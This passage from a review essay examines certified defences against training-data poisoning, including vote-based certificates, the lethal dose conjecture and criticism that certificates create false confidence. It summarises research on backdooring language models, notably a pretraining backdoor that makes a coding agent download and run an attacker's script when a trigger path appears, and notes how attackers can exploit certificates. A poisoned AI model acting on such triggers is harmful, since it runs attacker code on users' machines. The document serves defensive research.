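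Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, later kept the same vote but trained the models on a more varied mix of altered copies of the images. This roughly doubled the number of changes the vote tolerated on CIFAR-10 at similar certified accuracy, and more than tripled it on the traffic signs. If the gain applies at the median, the certificates would cover about 18 images on CIFAR-10 and 60 traffic signs, or 0.04% and 0.15% of the training data respectively.

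More recent papers have mostly extended certificates to cover more kinds of attack. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines a vote with random noise on the test image, so that one certificate covers both the poisoned data and the trigger. It uses mathematics from differential privacy, the theory of how much any one record can affect a computation. With N models and R changes to the data, a model drawn at random has at most an R/N chance of having learned from a changed part. If it has not learned from one, only the trigger can affect its answer, and the noise limits that effect.

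The theorem in that paper lets us calculate how much the guarantee against training-data changes shrinks when it also covers changes to the image. Suppose there are 100 parts and two possible answers, and the leading answer gets 95% of the votes across all the models and noisy copies of the image. If the attacker cannot change the image, the answer survives 44 changes to the training data. If the attacker can also move the image by half the noise level, it survives 38, and at the full noise level it survives 27. These reductions are modest, although the noise will also make the models less accurate and their votes less decisive.

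The same paper also certifies models trained with random noise in the training steps, and this method does not split the data. It reports that an earlier certificate of this type did not account for how the effect of poisoning grows with the number of changes, and it compares its results with a corrected version. So some published radii are probably too large. The noisy method, like Rose and Oprea's, requires many trained models to estimate the vote shares.

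Methods that follow ordinary training and bound all the parameters it could reach also avoid splitting the training data, but Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that voting methods scale to larger models than their own method does.

### A certificate for a language model's tool calls

The largest guarantee for a language model is a median radius of 249, which Ghitu and Wicker report for a vote of 500 models on tool calls. Their radius counts the changes an attacker needs, so the proof tolerates 248. A radius of 249 is 0.5% of the 50,000 fine-tuning examples, which covered the 150 most common tools in a public dataset. Each model learned from 100 of the examples.

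Ghitu and Wicker's median differs slightly from Levine and Feizi's statistic because it includes wrong tool calls, whereas Levine and Feizi count a wrong answer as uncertified. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, the vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, so certified accuracy could not exceed 67% at any budget.

The certificate also covers attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, by counting the changes needed to force it. This can take more changes than forcing just any wrong answer. Suppose 50 models vote 35, 12 and 3. Twelve changes are enough to put the runner-up ahead, but an attacker who wants the third answer needs 17 for it to lead 20 to 18. For the tool calls, Ghitu and Wicker treated every other valid call as a harmful target.

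The printed formula for this radius casts some doubt on the figure of 249. It gives the number of votes the target has when it draws level, but the attacker only has to change as many votes as the target needs to gain. The two numbers are equal if the target starts with no votes. If 300 copies vote for one tool, 198 for another and two for neither, the formula gives 249, although 52 changes would reverse the result. If the code follows the formula, a median of 249 could come from split votes as well as from nearly unanimous ones. Anyone relying on the number should recompute it from the vote counts.

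The original model responds in 0.3 seconds, but the vote takes 150 seconds on one GPU because each of the 500 copies has to answer in turn. A developer with enough hardware to run all the copies at once could get back to 0.3 seconds, but would still have to compute 500 responses to every request. Training is much less demanding, and Ghitu and Wicker put it at under two hours on a single GPU, including deployment.

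They also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy, so that the copies could share the computation in the first 13. This made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median radius from 249 to 163.

For ordinary text, the guarantees are much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker ran their test on human-preference data, using three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A vote of 20 copies can tolerate at most about nine changes. With the smallest model, the first token of the reply is guaranteed to stay the same for 94.6% of test prompts if an attacker makes one change, and for 45.5% if the attacker makes nine. Adding a run-off round to the vote raises these figures to 100% and 62%.

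A single reply needs many tokens, though, and at a budget of one change, only about the first six are certifiably stable on average. The run-off extends this to eight, which still seems too few to be useful to a user. Guarantees against specific harmful replies cover more tokens, about 20 at the same budget.

These figures apply when the attacker can choose a new full set of changes for each prompt. Ghitu and Wicker also calculated what one fixed set of changes could do to a batch of 100 prompts. With nine changes, the average number of tokens before an attacker could force a given harmful reply rose from 9 to 23 for the smallest model. A real attacker poisons the data once, so 23 is more realistic for someone who wants to affect many conversations. Someone who cares about only one conversation can still aim all nine changes at it.

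### An attack far beyond the certified budget

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack on the models trained on human preferences. They poisoned 10% of the dataset so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They compared one model trained on the whole dataset with a vote of 20 copies. The vote did better in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two sampling temperatures. In the worst case for the single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time. The vote cut this to 5.73%, which was the highest success rate against any vote.

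This result is encouraging for the method, but the certificate cannot explain it. The proof covered about nine changes, and 10% of the data is enough to put poison in all 20 parts.

One likely cause is that each copy trained on far fewer poisoned examples. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total amount of training equal, so the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each copy for 250. With the same share of poison, each copy had about a twentieth as many poisoned examples. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. A fair comparison would include a single copy trained for 250 steps, to separate the effect of the vote from that of shorter training.

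The attack also came from an existing benchmark, and Ghitu and Wicker describe no attempt to adapt it to a vote. An attacker who knew about the 20 copies might choose different examples. So, under the argument for certificates, people shouldn't rely on evidence like the drop from 48.9% to 5.73%. Wang and Feizi's result on ImageNet supports that caution, since their vote gave almost no protection against 1,281 images with a large black square.

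### The size of demonstrated attacks

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would have to supply about 420,000 tokens of text. The team trained 72 models in these experiments, with three random seeds for each setting, so the finding does not depend on a single run.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also cite an earlier attack by Wan and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a fine-tuned model treat chosen phrases as negative.

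Their pretraining backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and they did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then, using only clean data, trained them further into agents that run commands on a computer.

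The backdoor survived. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model downloaded and ran a script from an attacker-controlled address at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. For the two smaller models, the figures were 51.9% and 13.1%. With a trigger made of rare characters, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the script, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of clean models.

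A share of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much text as in the attack by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts. The largest model still ran the script on some prompts when poison made up only 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens. The gibberish attack used a similar amount, 420,000 tokens.

Attackers can probably place that much text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

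### Why 249 examples and 250 documents are not comparable

The certificate for 249 fine-tuning examples does not show that the defence almost matches the attack with 250 documents, because the two numbers measure different things.

The most important difference is that the attack happens in pretraining, which the certificate takes on trust.

The numbers are also different kinds of bound on what a defender wants to know, the size of the smallest successful attack. A certificate gives a lower bound for one input, while a demonstrated attack gives an upper bound for the particular behaviour the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, but a cleverer attacker might need only 50.

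They also attacked single models, whereas the certificate applies to a vote among 500 models. Nobody has shown that 250 examples would corrupt such a vote, and spreading them over 500 parts would leave most parts with one or none. The units also differ, and a tool-calling example may not have the same influence on a model as a web document of 1,680 tokens.

A meaningful comparison would use the same training set, model and attacker goal. The earlier fine-tuning attack with 100 examples at least concerns the same stage of training, and 248 tolerated changes would more than cover an attack of that size. But that attack also targeted a single model with a different task.

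To cover 250 documents inserted into pretraining data, a vote needs at least 501 models that all agree. The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting those tokens among 501 models would leave about 520 million for each, enough at the same ratio for a model of only about 26 million parameters.

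Covering 0.1% of a pretraining dataset is even less feasible. The rule for the largest share a vote can cover would limit each part to 500 documents, which is too few to pretrain a useful language model.

### The lethal dose conjecture

A better method than counting votes might do better than this, but perhaps not by much. Wang and colleagues proposed a limit on every possible defence, certified or not, which they call the lethal dose conjecture. Let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which any learning method can answer a given question reliably, and let N be the size of the training set. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than about

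N / n

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor that does not depend on N or n. An attacker who goes beyond this can push the chance of a correct answer down to that of a random guess. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and delete examples.

Suppose the best method needs 1,000 photographs to recognise the cat in a particular picture, and the training set contains 50,000. The limit is some constant times 50. A vote of 50 models, each trained on 1,000 of the photographs, can tolerate up to 25 changes, which is within a constant factor of the limit. The conjecture therefore implies that vote counting is already close to the best possible defence, as long as each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible.

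Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with a general argument about telling two data distributions apart. Suppose two possible distributions call for different answers to the same question and differ by 1% in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). A learner needs at least 50 clean examples to identify the real one noticeably better than by guessing. But an attacker who changes 1% of the examples on average, or 500 out of 50,000, can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other, so no defence can give the right answer in both cases. When the distributions are closer, the learner needs more clean data and the attacker needs fewer changes.

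Mangal and colleagues rely on a similar condition when they argue that test-time robustness need not reduce accuracy. They assume that inputs with different correct answers are at least 2ε apart. For training data, the corresponding distance is the number of changes needed to turn one plausible dataset into another that calls for a different answer, and a better algorithm cannot increase it.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three special cases. In the easiest, the learner can already sort the examples perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. This takes a number of examples proportional to k, and an attacker can defeat any learner by changing a share of the data proportional to 1/k. For example, swapping the labels of two groups affects about 2/k of the data. In the hardest case, every input has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise.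 In the third, each class is a round cloud of points, and the clouds may overlap.

No general proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a related result. On some problems, every learner suffers extra error that grows at least in proportion to √(dη), where η is the share of the data an attacker controls and d measures how rich the class of possible models is. The attacker therefore needs a share proportional to 1/d to cause a fixed amount of damage. Richer classes generally need more data, so this resembles the conjecture, but the theorem concerns the hardest problems, while the conjecture covers each individual question.

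The conjecture is harder to extend to attacks on a model's overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the limit over all test inputs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that this treats each input as if it had its own set of poisoned examples, when the attacker has to use the same set against all of them. A model could therefore be more robust overall than the average suggests.

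If the conjecture is right, the guarantee can be made larger by collecting more data or by learning from less. Learning from less explains the improvement that Wang and colleagues got from altered copies of images. With those copies, models reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 from half as many images, and on the traffic signs from a quarter to a third as many, so the defenders could use more parts without making each model worse.

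The conjecture also allows for stronger defences of large models than the attack by Souly and colleagues might suggest. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough even when the clean data grew more than twentyfold. Under the conjecture, the tolerable number can grow in proportion to the data if n stays the same, so ordinary training may be far less robust than the best possible defence. But a developer who trains a larger model usually wants it to learn things that take more data, which raises n.

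For rare facts, more data may not help. If a fact appears in three documents out of a billion, no method can learn it reliably without seeing a large part of the dataset. N/n therefore stays small however large N becomes, and an attacker needs only a handful of documents. No certificate will give a large radius for such a question unless the model gets the answer from a source other than the training data covered by the proof.

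Fine-tuning a pretrained model keeps n small. Each of Ghitu and Wicker's copies could learn its task from 100 examples because the base model already knew a great deal about language and software. That allowed 500 parts, which would not have been possible with a model trained from scratch. But the size of the certificate depends on the base model's existing knowledge, which the certificate does not protect.

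## The argument that certificates create false confidence

A small guarantee is useful to people who know how small it is, but Cullen and colleagues doubt that most users will know. In their 2025 position paper, they argue that certificates may be "security theater", which makes people feel safe without protecting them, and that they may even make a system less secure.

The position paper comes from four insiders, who all worked on a certificate against poisoning that appeared in 2023. But it is mainly about test-time attacks and mentions attacks on training data only briefly, so it is unclear whether its claims carry over to poisoning.

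### The claims in the position paper

Cullen and colleagues object to researchers calling these methods "certified defences" that provide "guarantees", because this suggests protection against anything an attacker might do. An ordinary defence is meant to make attacks harder, whereas a certificate only measures how far an input is from the nearest one that the model would classify differently.

That distance also depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a certificate for a 28-by-28-pixel image covers any change with an ordinary (Euclidean) length of up to 1. Brightening each of the 784 pixels by 0.04 makes a change of length 1.12, which the certificate does not cover, although few people would notice it. Similar mismatches occur in poisoning, for example when a certificate covers replaced examples but the attacker inserts new ones.

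Cullen and colleagues also argue that an attacked input can still receive a certificate. Researchers often describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, meaning an input altered to fool the model. This is right only if the model's current answer is correct. If an attacker has already changed the model's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", the radius may measure the distance back to "panda". They state as a theorem that a certificate of any size can belong to a right or wrong answer, so it does not show whether anyone attacked the input. They conclude that users get reliable information only when a certificate is missing.

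Critics of these certificates also warn that publishing them helps attackers, who can use each one to rule out attacks that are not worth trying. They would share certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model.

Finally, Cullen and colleagues expect certificates to make developers complacent and to draw attention away from other defences. People who believe their model is certifiably robust may see no need for them.

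### Certified answers from poisoned data

An answer the attacker chose can receive a poisoning certificate, as it does when poison has reached 45 of the 50 parts of the training data. Even then, the certificate gives the defender some information about the attacker.

Let D be the clean dataset, which the defender never sees, and D′ the dataset the defender received. Write d(D, D′) for the number of insertions and deletions that separate them. Suppose the defender uses D′ to calculate a certified radius of r for an input x. If the attacker made at most r changes, then d(D, D′) ≤ r, and a model trained on the clean data would have given the same answer:

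A(D, x) = A(D′, x).

Levine and Feizi's theorem allows this step because it covers any two training sets that differ by at most r insertions and deletions, regardless of which one contains the poison.

If a certified answer is wrong, either the clean data would have led to the same mistake or a scope condition failed. If the certified radius is 11, an attacker who caused the mistake must have made at least 12 changes or used a route that the proof doesn't cover, such as poisoning the base model. The certificate can therefore rule out a small amount of poison as the cause of an answer, although it cannot detect whether the data was poisoned.

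The argument works only if the threat model is symmetric. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) defines its certificate relative to the clean dataset, D. With high probability, training on any dataset D′ within a certain distance of D gives the same classification as training on D. A defender can reverse this definition because the distance from D to D′ equals the distance from D′ to D.

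If an attacker can only insert examples, the clean dataset is smaller than the poisoned dataset D′. A certificate against further insertions into D′ covers larger datasets, so it doesn't cover the clean one. The defender needs a certificate against deletions.

Rose and Oprea's limits also work in both directions if the distance measure is symmetric, and they cover the test image as well as the training data. Suppose their method certifies an answer for a received dataset and an image that may contain a trigger. If the clean dataset and the original image are both within the limits, they would have produced the same answer.

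Cullen and colleagues accept the test-time version of this argument. They agree that the prediction is stable if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance, but note that real attackers need not do so. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone has good reason to believe the assumed limit on the attacker. Their claim that only a missing certificate is informative seems wrong for poisoning. If the limit is believable, a certificate shows that the attacker did not cause the prediction, whereas a missing certificate may only mean that the method was too crude to find a proof.

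### Spoofed certificates

Some attacks aim to get a wrong answer certified. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the first of these, which targeted image classifiers at test time. The changes to the images were large by the certifier's measure but smooth enough to look natural, and they moved the images far into the region the classifier assigns to a wrong class. On average, the altered images had larger certified radii than the originals at all four noise levels tested on CIFAR-10, but at only one of three on ImageNet.

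In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues got similar results with much smaller changes, confined to the parts of the image that most affect the model's answer. At the lowest noise level, their attack fooled a group of three ImageNet models almost every time, compared with about 40% of the time for the earlier attack. In one case, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. A change of length 4 produced a wrong answer with a radius of 1.23, while the earlier attack needed a change of length 13.28 to reach a radius of 1.14.

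Both teams say that the certificates remain correct. The altered image is stable within its radius, but it must be far from the original because two certified regions with different answers cannot overlap. In the example, the images had to be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 apart.

The same reasoning gives the cost of a spoofed poisoning certificate. Suppose the clean dataset D leads to one answer with a radius of r₁ and the poisoned dataset D′ leads to another with a radius of r₂. Then

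d(D, D′) ≥ r₁ + r₂ + 1.

If D and D′ were any closer, some dataset between them would lie within both radii and would have to produce both answers. The table applies this to a vote of 50 models on a photograph of a cat, assuming the worst case, in which every change switches one vote from cat to dog.

| Changes by the attacker | Cat | Dog | Fox | Answer | Radius on the received data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
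| 0 | 35 | 12 | 3 | Cat | 11 |
| 11 | 24 | 23 | 3 | Cat | 0 |
| 12 | 23 | 24 | 3 | Dog | 0 |
| 23 | 12 | 35 | 3 | Dog | 11 |

An attacker can make the answer wrong with 12 changes, but needs 23 to give the wrong answer as large a certificate as the right one had. So a large radius makes the attacker's job harder, although 23 examples are not much of an obstacle to someone who can supply hundreds.

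Nobody seems to have published an attack designed to produce large poisoning certificates. Attackers may not need one, because adding more poison also produces large certificates. In Wang and Feizi's ImageNet experiment, the attacker's class won almost every vote once enough training images contained the black square. Whenever it won by three votes or more, a defender who counted the votes would have certified the attacker's answer.

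The second row of the table shows a different kind of attack, in which eleven changes can remove the answer's certificate but cannot alter the answer. This matters if the system refuses to act on uncertified answers. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrated such an attack on test-time certificates, in systems that pass an input to a fallback, such as a human operator, whenever the certifier fails. Poisoning 1% of the training data allowed a trigger in the input to make the certifier fail, which reduced the share of inputs it certified by up to 95 percentage points. The certifier issued no false certificates, but the attack could overload the fallback.

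*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes a related attack that used correctly labelled poison to reduce a chosen class's average test-time radius by more than 30%.

These two papers give good evidence that test-time certificates do not protect against poisoned training data, which the certificates' threat models exclude. A vote-based poisoning certificate limits the damage, since each insertion or deletion lowers the radius by at most one. But if a system sends every low-radius answer to an employee, the employee could still receive more answers than they can check.

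### Published certificates as a guide for attackers

The evidence that certificates help attackers also comes mostly from test-time attacks. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses the certified radius to skip changes that cannot succeed. Once the attack has fooled the model, it uses the altered image's certificate to shrink the change while keeping the model's answer wrong.

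On CIFAR-10, at the lower of two noise levels, the new attack's median successful change had a length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the next best attack. On ImageNet the median fell from 2.05 to 1.14, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for a standard attack. Hiding the radius does not prevent this, because anyone who knows the noise level and how often the model gives each answer can recalculate it. Cullen and colleagues' 2024 paper extends the warning to backdoor certificates but does not test any.

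Someone attacking a finished model can try a small change, look at the new certificate and try again. A poisoning attacker usually acts before the defender has trained the models or calculated any radii. Published radii could still help the poisoning attacker if the developer later retrains on data from the same sources, because the attacker could look up which answers have the least protection.

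The attacker can also calculate certificates without the defender's help. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, did this for graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as members of a social network. Their attacker can add or remove a limited number of connections before training and wants to cause as many errors as possible. The attacker estimates how many changed connections each item's classification would provably withstand, then concentrates on the items with the lowest estimates. Wang, Pang and Dong report that this substantially improved existing attacks.

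This is the closest published parallel for poisoning. It suggests that certificates can help an attacker choose targets, but it gives little reason to keep certificates secret, because this attacker never sees the defender's certificates.

### Whether the theorem is false, irrelevant or misread

People who say that certificates create false confidence may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: the theorem behind a certificate is false, it does not cover likely attacks, or users misread it.

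Very little evidence suggests that the main poisoning theorems are false. The proof for partition aggregation is only a few lines long, and no attack has contradicted it. The known problems are in other work, such as an earlier certificate based on differential privacy, which appears to contain an error, and a test-time certifier in which Tobler and colleagues found bugs. These problems are good reasons to check proofs and code, but the spoofing attacks did not rely on them and would work even against software without bugs.

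The charge of irrelevance has much better support. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned machine-learning malware detectors. Developers often take the training labels for these detectors from antivirus programs. The researchers altered files slightly so that antivirus programs mislabelled them, but the files still looked almost unchanged to a detector. They needed no access to the detector or its training process, only a developer who would collect the files along with their labels.

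The detectors misclassified an average of 92% of the 60 targets when the labels came from 13 antivirus programs and the attack used about 100 poisoned files per target (0.06% of the training set). Their performance on other files barely changed. Yang and colleagues then tried partition aggregation with five parts, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. When the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone, partition aggregation reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 89%.

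None of this contradicts the theorem. Five votes can certify a prediction against at most two insertions, and the attack used about 100 for each target. To cover 100, a developer would need at least 201 parts, even if every vote agreed. Yang and colleagues tested a very small vote against a large attack, and it helped only a little. Their attack would also have fallen outside the threat model of anyone who assumed that labels from established antivirus companies were correct.

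How far this charge applies depends on the system. A certificate against nine changes may be irrelevant for a model trained on public uploads but worthwhile for one trained on records that a few vetted employees enter by hand.

Cullen and colleagues argue most strongly that people misread certificates, but this charge has the least direct evidence. They give plausible reasons to expect misreading but offer no study of people reading certificates. The word "certification" could cause confusion because, as Mangal and colleagues point out, it means different things at different stages of building and using a model. A developer might measure certified accuracy on a test set before release, and a customer might take it as a guarantee for every answer after release.

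The nearest evidence comes from two studies that Cullen and colleagues cite on differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the published results of an analysis. In online experiments by Xiong and colleagues (2020), people understood these guarantees better when the description explained the practical consequences rather than the technique. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022) tested whether people would share more of their browsing history after reading explanations that left out how weak the protection might be. The explanations made little difference, and most people had decided before they read about the protection.

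The first result supports the idea that wording affects understanding. The second fits poorly with the theory that guarantees make people feel safe enough to take risks. We can't infer much about engineers from either result, because the participants were members of the public deciding whether to share their own data.

No published study seems to have tested how people interpret a poisoning certificate, or whether developers drop other defences once they have one. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing the same system to two groups of engineers, mentioning a certificate to only one group, and asking both which checks on the training data they would keep.

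### Two replies and the answers to them

One objection that Cullen and colleagues consider is that partial protection is still useful. They agree that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but they think security theatre is the more likely result as long as people present certificates as definitive proof of robustness. Users may then neglect defences that would have protected them better.

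The reply is right about the model itself. A vote that withstands nine insertions will withstand them regardless of what its users believe, and Wang and Feizi found that voting often gives some protection beyond the certified budget. Whether the whole system becomes safer depends on what else its users change.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 attacks stay within the certified budget and fail, while the other 80 succeed unless something else stops them. Suppose also that screening the training data stops half of all attacks, whatever their size. Screening alone lets 50 attacks through, and adding the certificate reduces this to 40. But if the developer replaces the screening with the certificate, 80 get through. With these made-up numbers, the certificate is worth adding, but not if the developer drops the screening as a result.

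Dropping other defences because of a certificate is especially risky with poisoning, because those defences help justify the budget the certificate assumes. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from and limiting the number or weight of very similar files. These checks make it harder to insert hundreds of poisoned examples, which makes a small budget more believable.

The other reply is that researchers are not to blame if people misuse a proof. Cullen and colleagues discuss a version of this reply, which holds that certificates are still tools for technical users and that clearer presentation can come later. They answer that technical users also need to understand the limits, and that the results reach managers and customers who may overestimate them if nobody explains their scope.

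A misreading does not make a proof less valid, but many readers never read the theorem. Researchers bear some responsibility for the misreading if they choose a title, an abstract or wording such as "guarantee" that implies more than the theorem proves. They bear less if they state the limits clearly and a salesperson leaves them out.

### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers had a similar argument two decades ago. In "Another Look at 'Provable Security'" (2007), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes objected to their field's use of the word "proof". A typical security proof shows that anyone who can break a scheme in a specified way can also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Koblitz and Menezes argued that "proof" suggests complete certainty, although the problem may turn out to be easy, an attacker may do something the model leaves out, or the proof may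 contain a mistake. One of their examples was the encryption method OAEP, whose designers published a security proof in 1994. Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof in 2001, after OAEP had become part of a widely used standard. Other researchers soon supplied a new proof for the version in use.

Oded Goldreich replied to an early version of the criticism in "On Post-Modern Cryptography" (2006), arguing that it rested on basic misunderstandings of theoretical research. Cryptographers kept proving theorems, and exact definitions of the attacker remain central to the field.

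Unlike many cryptographic proofs, poisoning certificates based on counting votes don't rely on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard to solve, and a reader can check the argument in a few minutes. But they cover weaker attackers. A cryptographic proof usually aims to cover attackers with more computing power than anyone has, as long as they attack in the specified way. A poisoning certificate for a CIFAR-10 classifier may cover only an attacker who can insert nine images, which almost anybody can do.

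## How papers word their guarantees

Papers that present a poisoning certificate usually state their threat model, but in different places. Some define the attacker in the abstract. Others leave important limits to a later section or to a statement after the conclusion, which fewer people read. ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, gives only the title, abstract and citation for the work on gradient-based training by Sosnin and colleagues. Anyone who reads only that page sees the claim that the work needs no change to "the model or learning algorithm", but none of the conditions in the body of the paper.

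### Broad titles with definitions in the abstract

Steinhardt and colleagues put "Certified Defenses" in their title, but in the abstract they call their results "approximate upper bounds" and list the two assumptions behind the approximation. Their theorem bounds only a model's loss (a measure of its error) on the training data, and it requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Extending the bound to errors on new data depends on the two assumptions.

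"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" could word its experimental results more carefully. Its abstract says that two image datasets are "resilient to attack" even under a simple defence. For a defender who has to estimate the centre of each class, the paper could certify this only when the poison amounted to no more than 5% of the clean data. The most important caveat for a developer deciding whether to rely on the certificate is in the closing discussion. It says that the bounds are for assessing defences "in the design stage" and do not guarantee the performance of a deployed model, because calculating them requires the clean data.

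Levine and Feizi's title promises a defence against "General Poisoning Attacks", and their abstract defines the general attacker as someone who inserts or deletes a bounded number of examples. According to the abstract, the guarantee for at least half of test images covers nine insertions on CIFAR-10 and more than 500 on MNIST. The abstract mentions that the certificate also covers altered images and labels, but readers could overestimate how many, because only the introduction explains that each alteration counts as two changes.

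Levine and Feizi's theorem contains none of these numbers, only the formula for an answer's radius, which is how many changes the answer survives. They got "at least half" by applying the formula to particular test sets. Another developer can reuse the theorem but has to measure the radii again.

### Two meanings of "unbounded"

In their abstract, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues claim to cover "bounded and unbounded manipulations" of the training data. In the unbounded case, an attacker can give each poisoned example any content but can still poison only a limited number of examples. Ghitu and Wicker use the word the same way. They say they consider "unbounded, general poisoning attacks" but then limit the number of changes.

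*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits how long the attacker is active but not how many examples they can poison. Wang and Feizi argue that an attacker who can post poisoned text online can always post more. The defender trains a separate model on each month of data, and the most recent models vote. Someone who began posting within the last seven months can affect only the seven newest models, however much they post.

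Suppose that 24 monthly models vote on the category of a news headline. Twenty vote for politics, and the four oldest vote for travel. An attacker who controls the seven newest models can narrow the vote to 13 against 11, but politics still wins. An attacker who controls eight can force a tie, so the answer is certified against any attack that began within the last seven months.

Wang and Feizi tested this method on 191,939 news headlines from HuffPost. With 24 models, a sizeable share of the test headlines had certificates against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier. Without any attack, a single model would have classified only about 54% of headlines correctly, so "sizeable" refers to a share of that 54%.

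The proof assumes that attackers cannot forge the dates on their data. It also excludes attackers who spread their poison over a long period. The threat model covers a million poisoned headlines in the past week, but one poisoned headline a month for two years reaches all 24 models. Wang and Feizi state in their abstract that attacks must be "temporally bounded", but their conclusion repeats the claim about unlimited poison without the condition. Someone who quotes only that sentence from the conclusion would greatly overstate the guarantee.

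### Limits that appear only in the body

Rose and Oprea name most of their attacker's limits in the abstract: the number of corrupted examples, the size of the changes to features and labels, and the change to the test input. They don't say that the attacker cannot insert or delete examples until the threat-model section. Their paragraph on limitations also omits this restriction. It covers the cost of training thousands of models, the information about the dataset that the method ignores, and the difficulty of choosing the best noise. This helps a researcher who wants to improve the method, but not a developer who wants to know which attacks the certificate doesn't cover.

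Sosnin, Müller and colleagues say in their abstract that they leave the learning algorithm unmodified and that they cover unbounded manipulations. These claims conflict when manipulations are unbounded, because they explain in the methods section that this case requires gradient clipping, which modifies the algorithm. Even against weaker attackers, a developer may have to train differently, since they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

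The same abstract mentions demonstrations in medical imaging and autonomous driving. In the medical experiment, the team trained a retinal scan classifier without the rarest class, then added that class and retrained only one layer. They assumed that only scans from the added class could be poisoned. In the driving experiment, they retrained the last layers of a steering model on one video and assumed that an attacker could alter only the labels. Both certificates therefore assume that the earlier training data was not poisoned.

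Their guarantee is larger than it first appears. They introduce the budget n as a number of examples in the dataset, but later explain that the algorithm allows n poisoned examples in every batch. If n is 100 and the training data fills ten batches, the certificate covers any 100 altered examples, and it covers 1,000 if they are spread evenly across the batches. Anyone comparing this budget with one that counts examples in the whole dataset would underrate the guarantee.

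In their later paper on exact certification, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues claim guarantees for "a broad class of poisoning threats" and refer to the sections that define the threats and the assumptions. These references help readers who have the whole paper, but not those who see the claim quoted elsewhere.

| Paper | Title | Abstract | Theorem | A limit stated elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | "Certified Defenses" | "Approximate upper bounds" and two assumptions | Limits the loss on the training data | Discussion: for the design stage |
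| Levine and Feizi | "General Poisoning Attacks" | A bounded number of insertions or deletions | One input, with a fixed training method | Introduction: an edit counts as two changes |
| Wang and Feizi | "Temporal Robustness" | Unlimited poison within a limited time | A limit on when the attack began or how long it lasted | Threat model: attackers cannot forge dates |
| Sosnin, Müller and colleagues | "Certified Robustness" | No change to the learning algorithm | Limits the parameters that training can reach | Methods: clipping for unbounded attackers |
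| Rose and Oprea | "Backdoor Poisoning Attacks" | Limits on the number and size of changes | One input, within four stated limits | Threat model: no insertions or deletions |
| Ghitu and Wicker | "Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification" | "Certified deployment" | One target token, below a stated budget | Impact statement: other kinds of attack |

### Ghitu and Wicker's abstract and impact statement

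The contrast is sharpest in Ghitu and Wicker's paper on language models. They end the abstract by saying that their contributions "enable certified deployment of language models in security-critical applications", and the only reservation they give in that sentence is that responses are slow.

In an impact statement after its conclusion, the paper says that its certificates address "a specific threat model". It lists test-time evasion, prompt-based attacks and triggered backdoors as "critical open challenges" for secure deployment, and describes the work as a step towards certifiable security.

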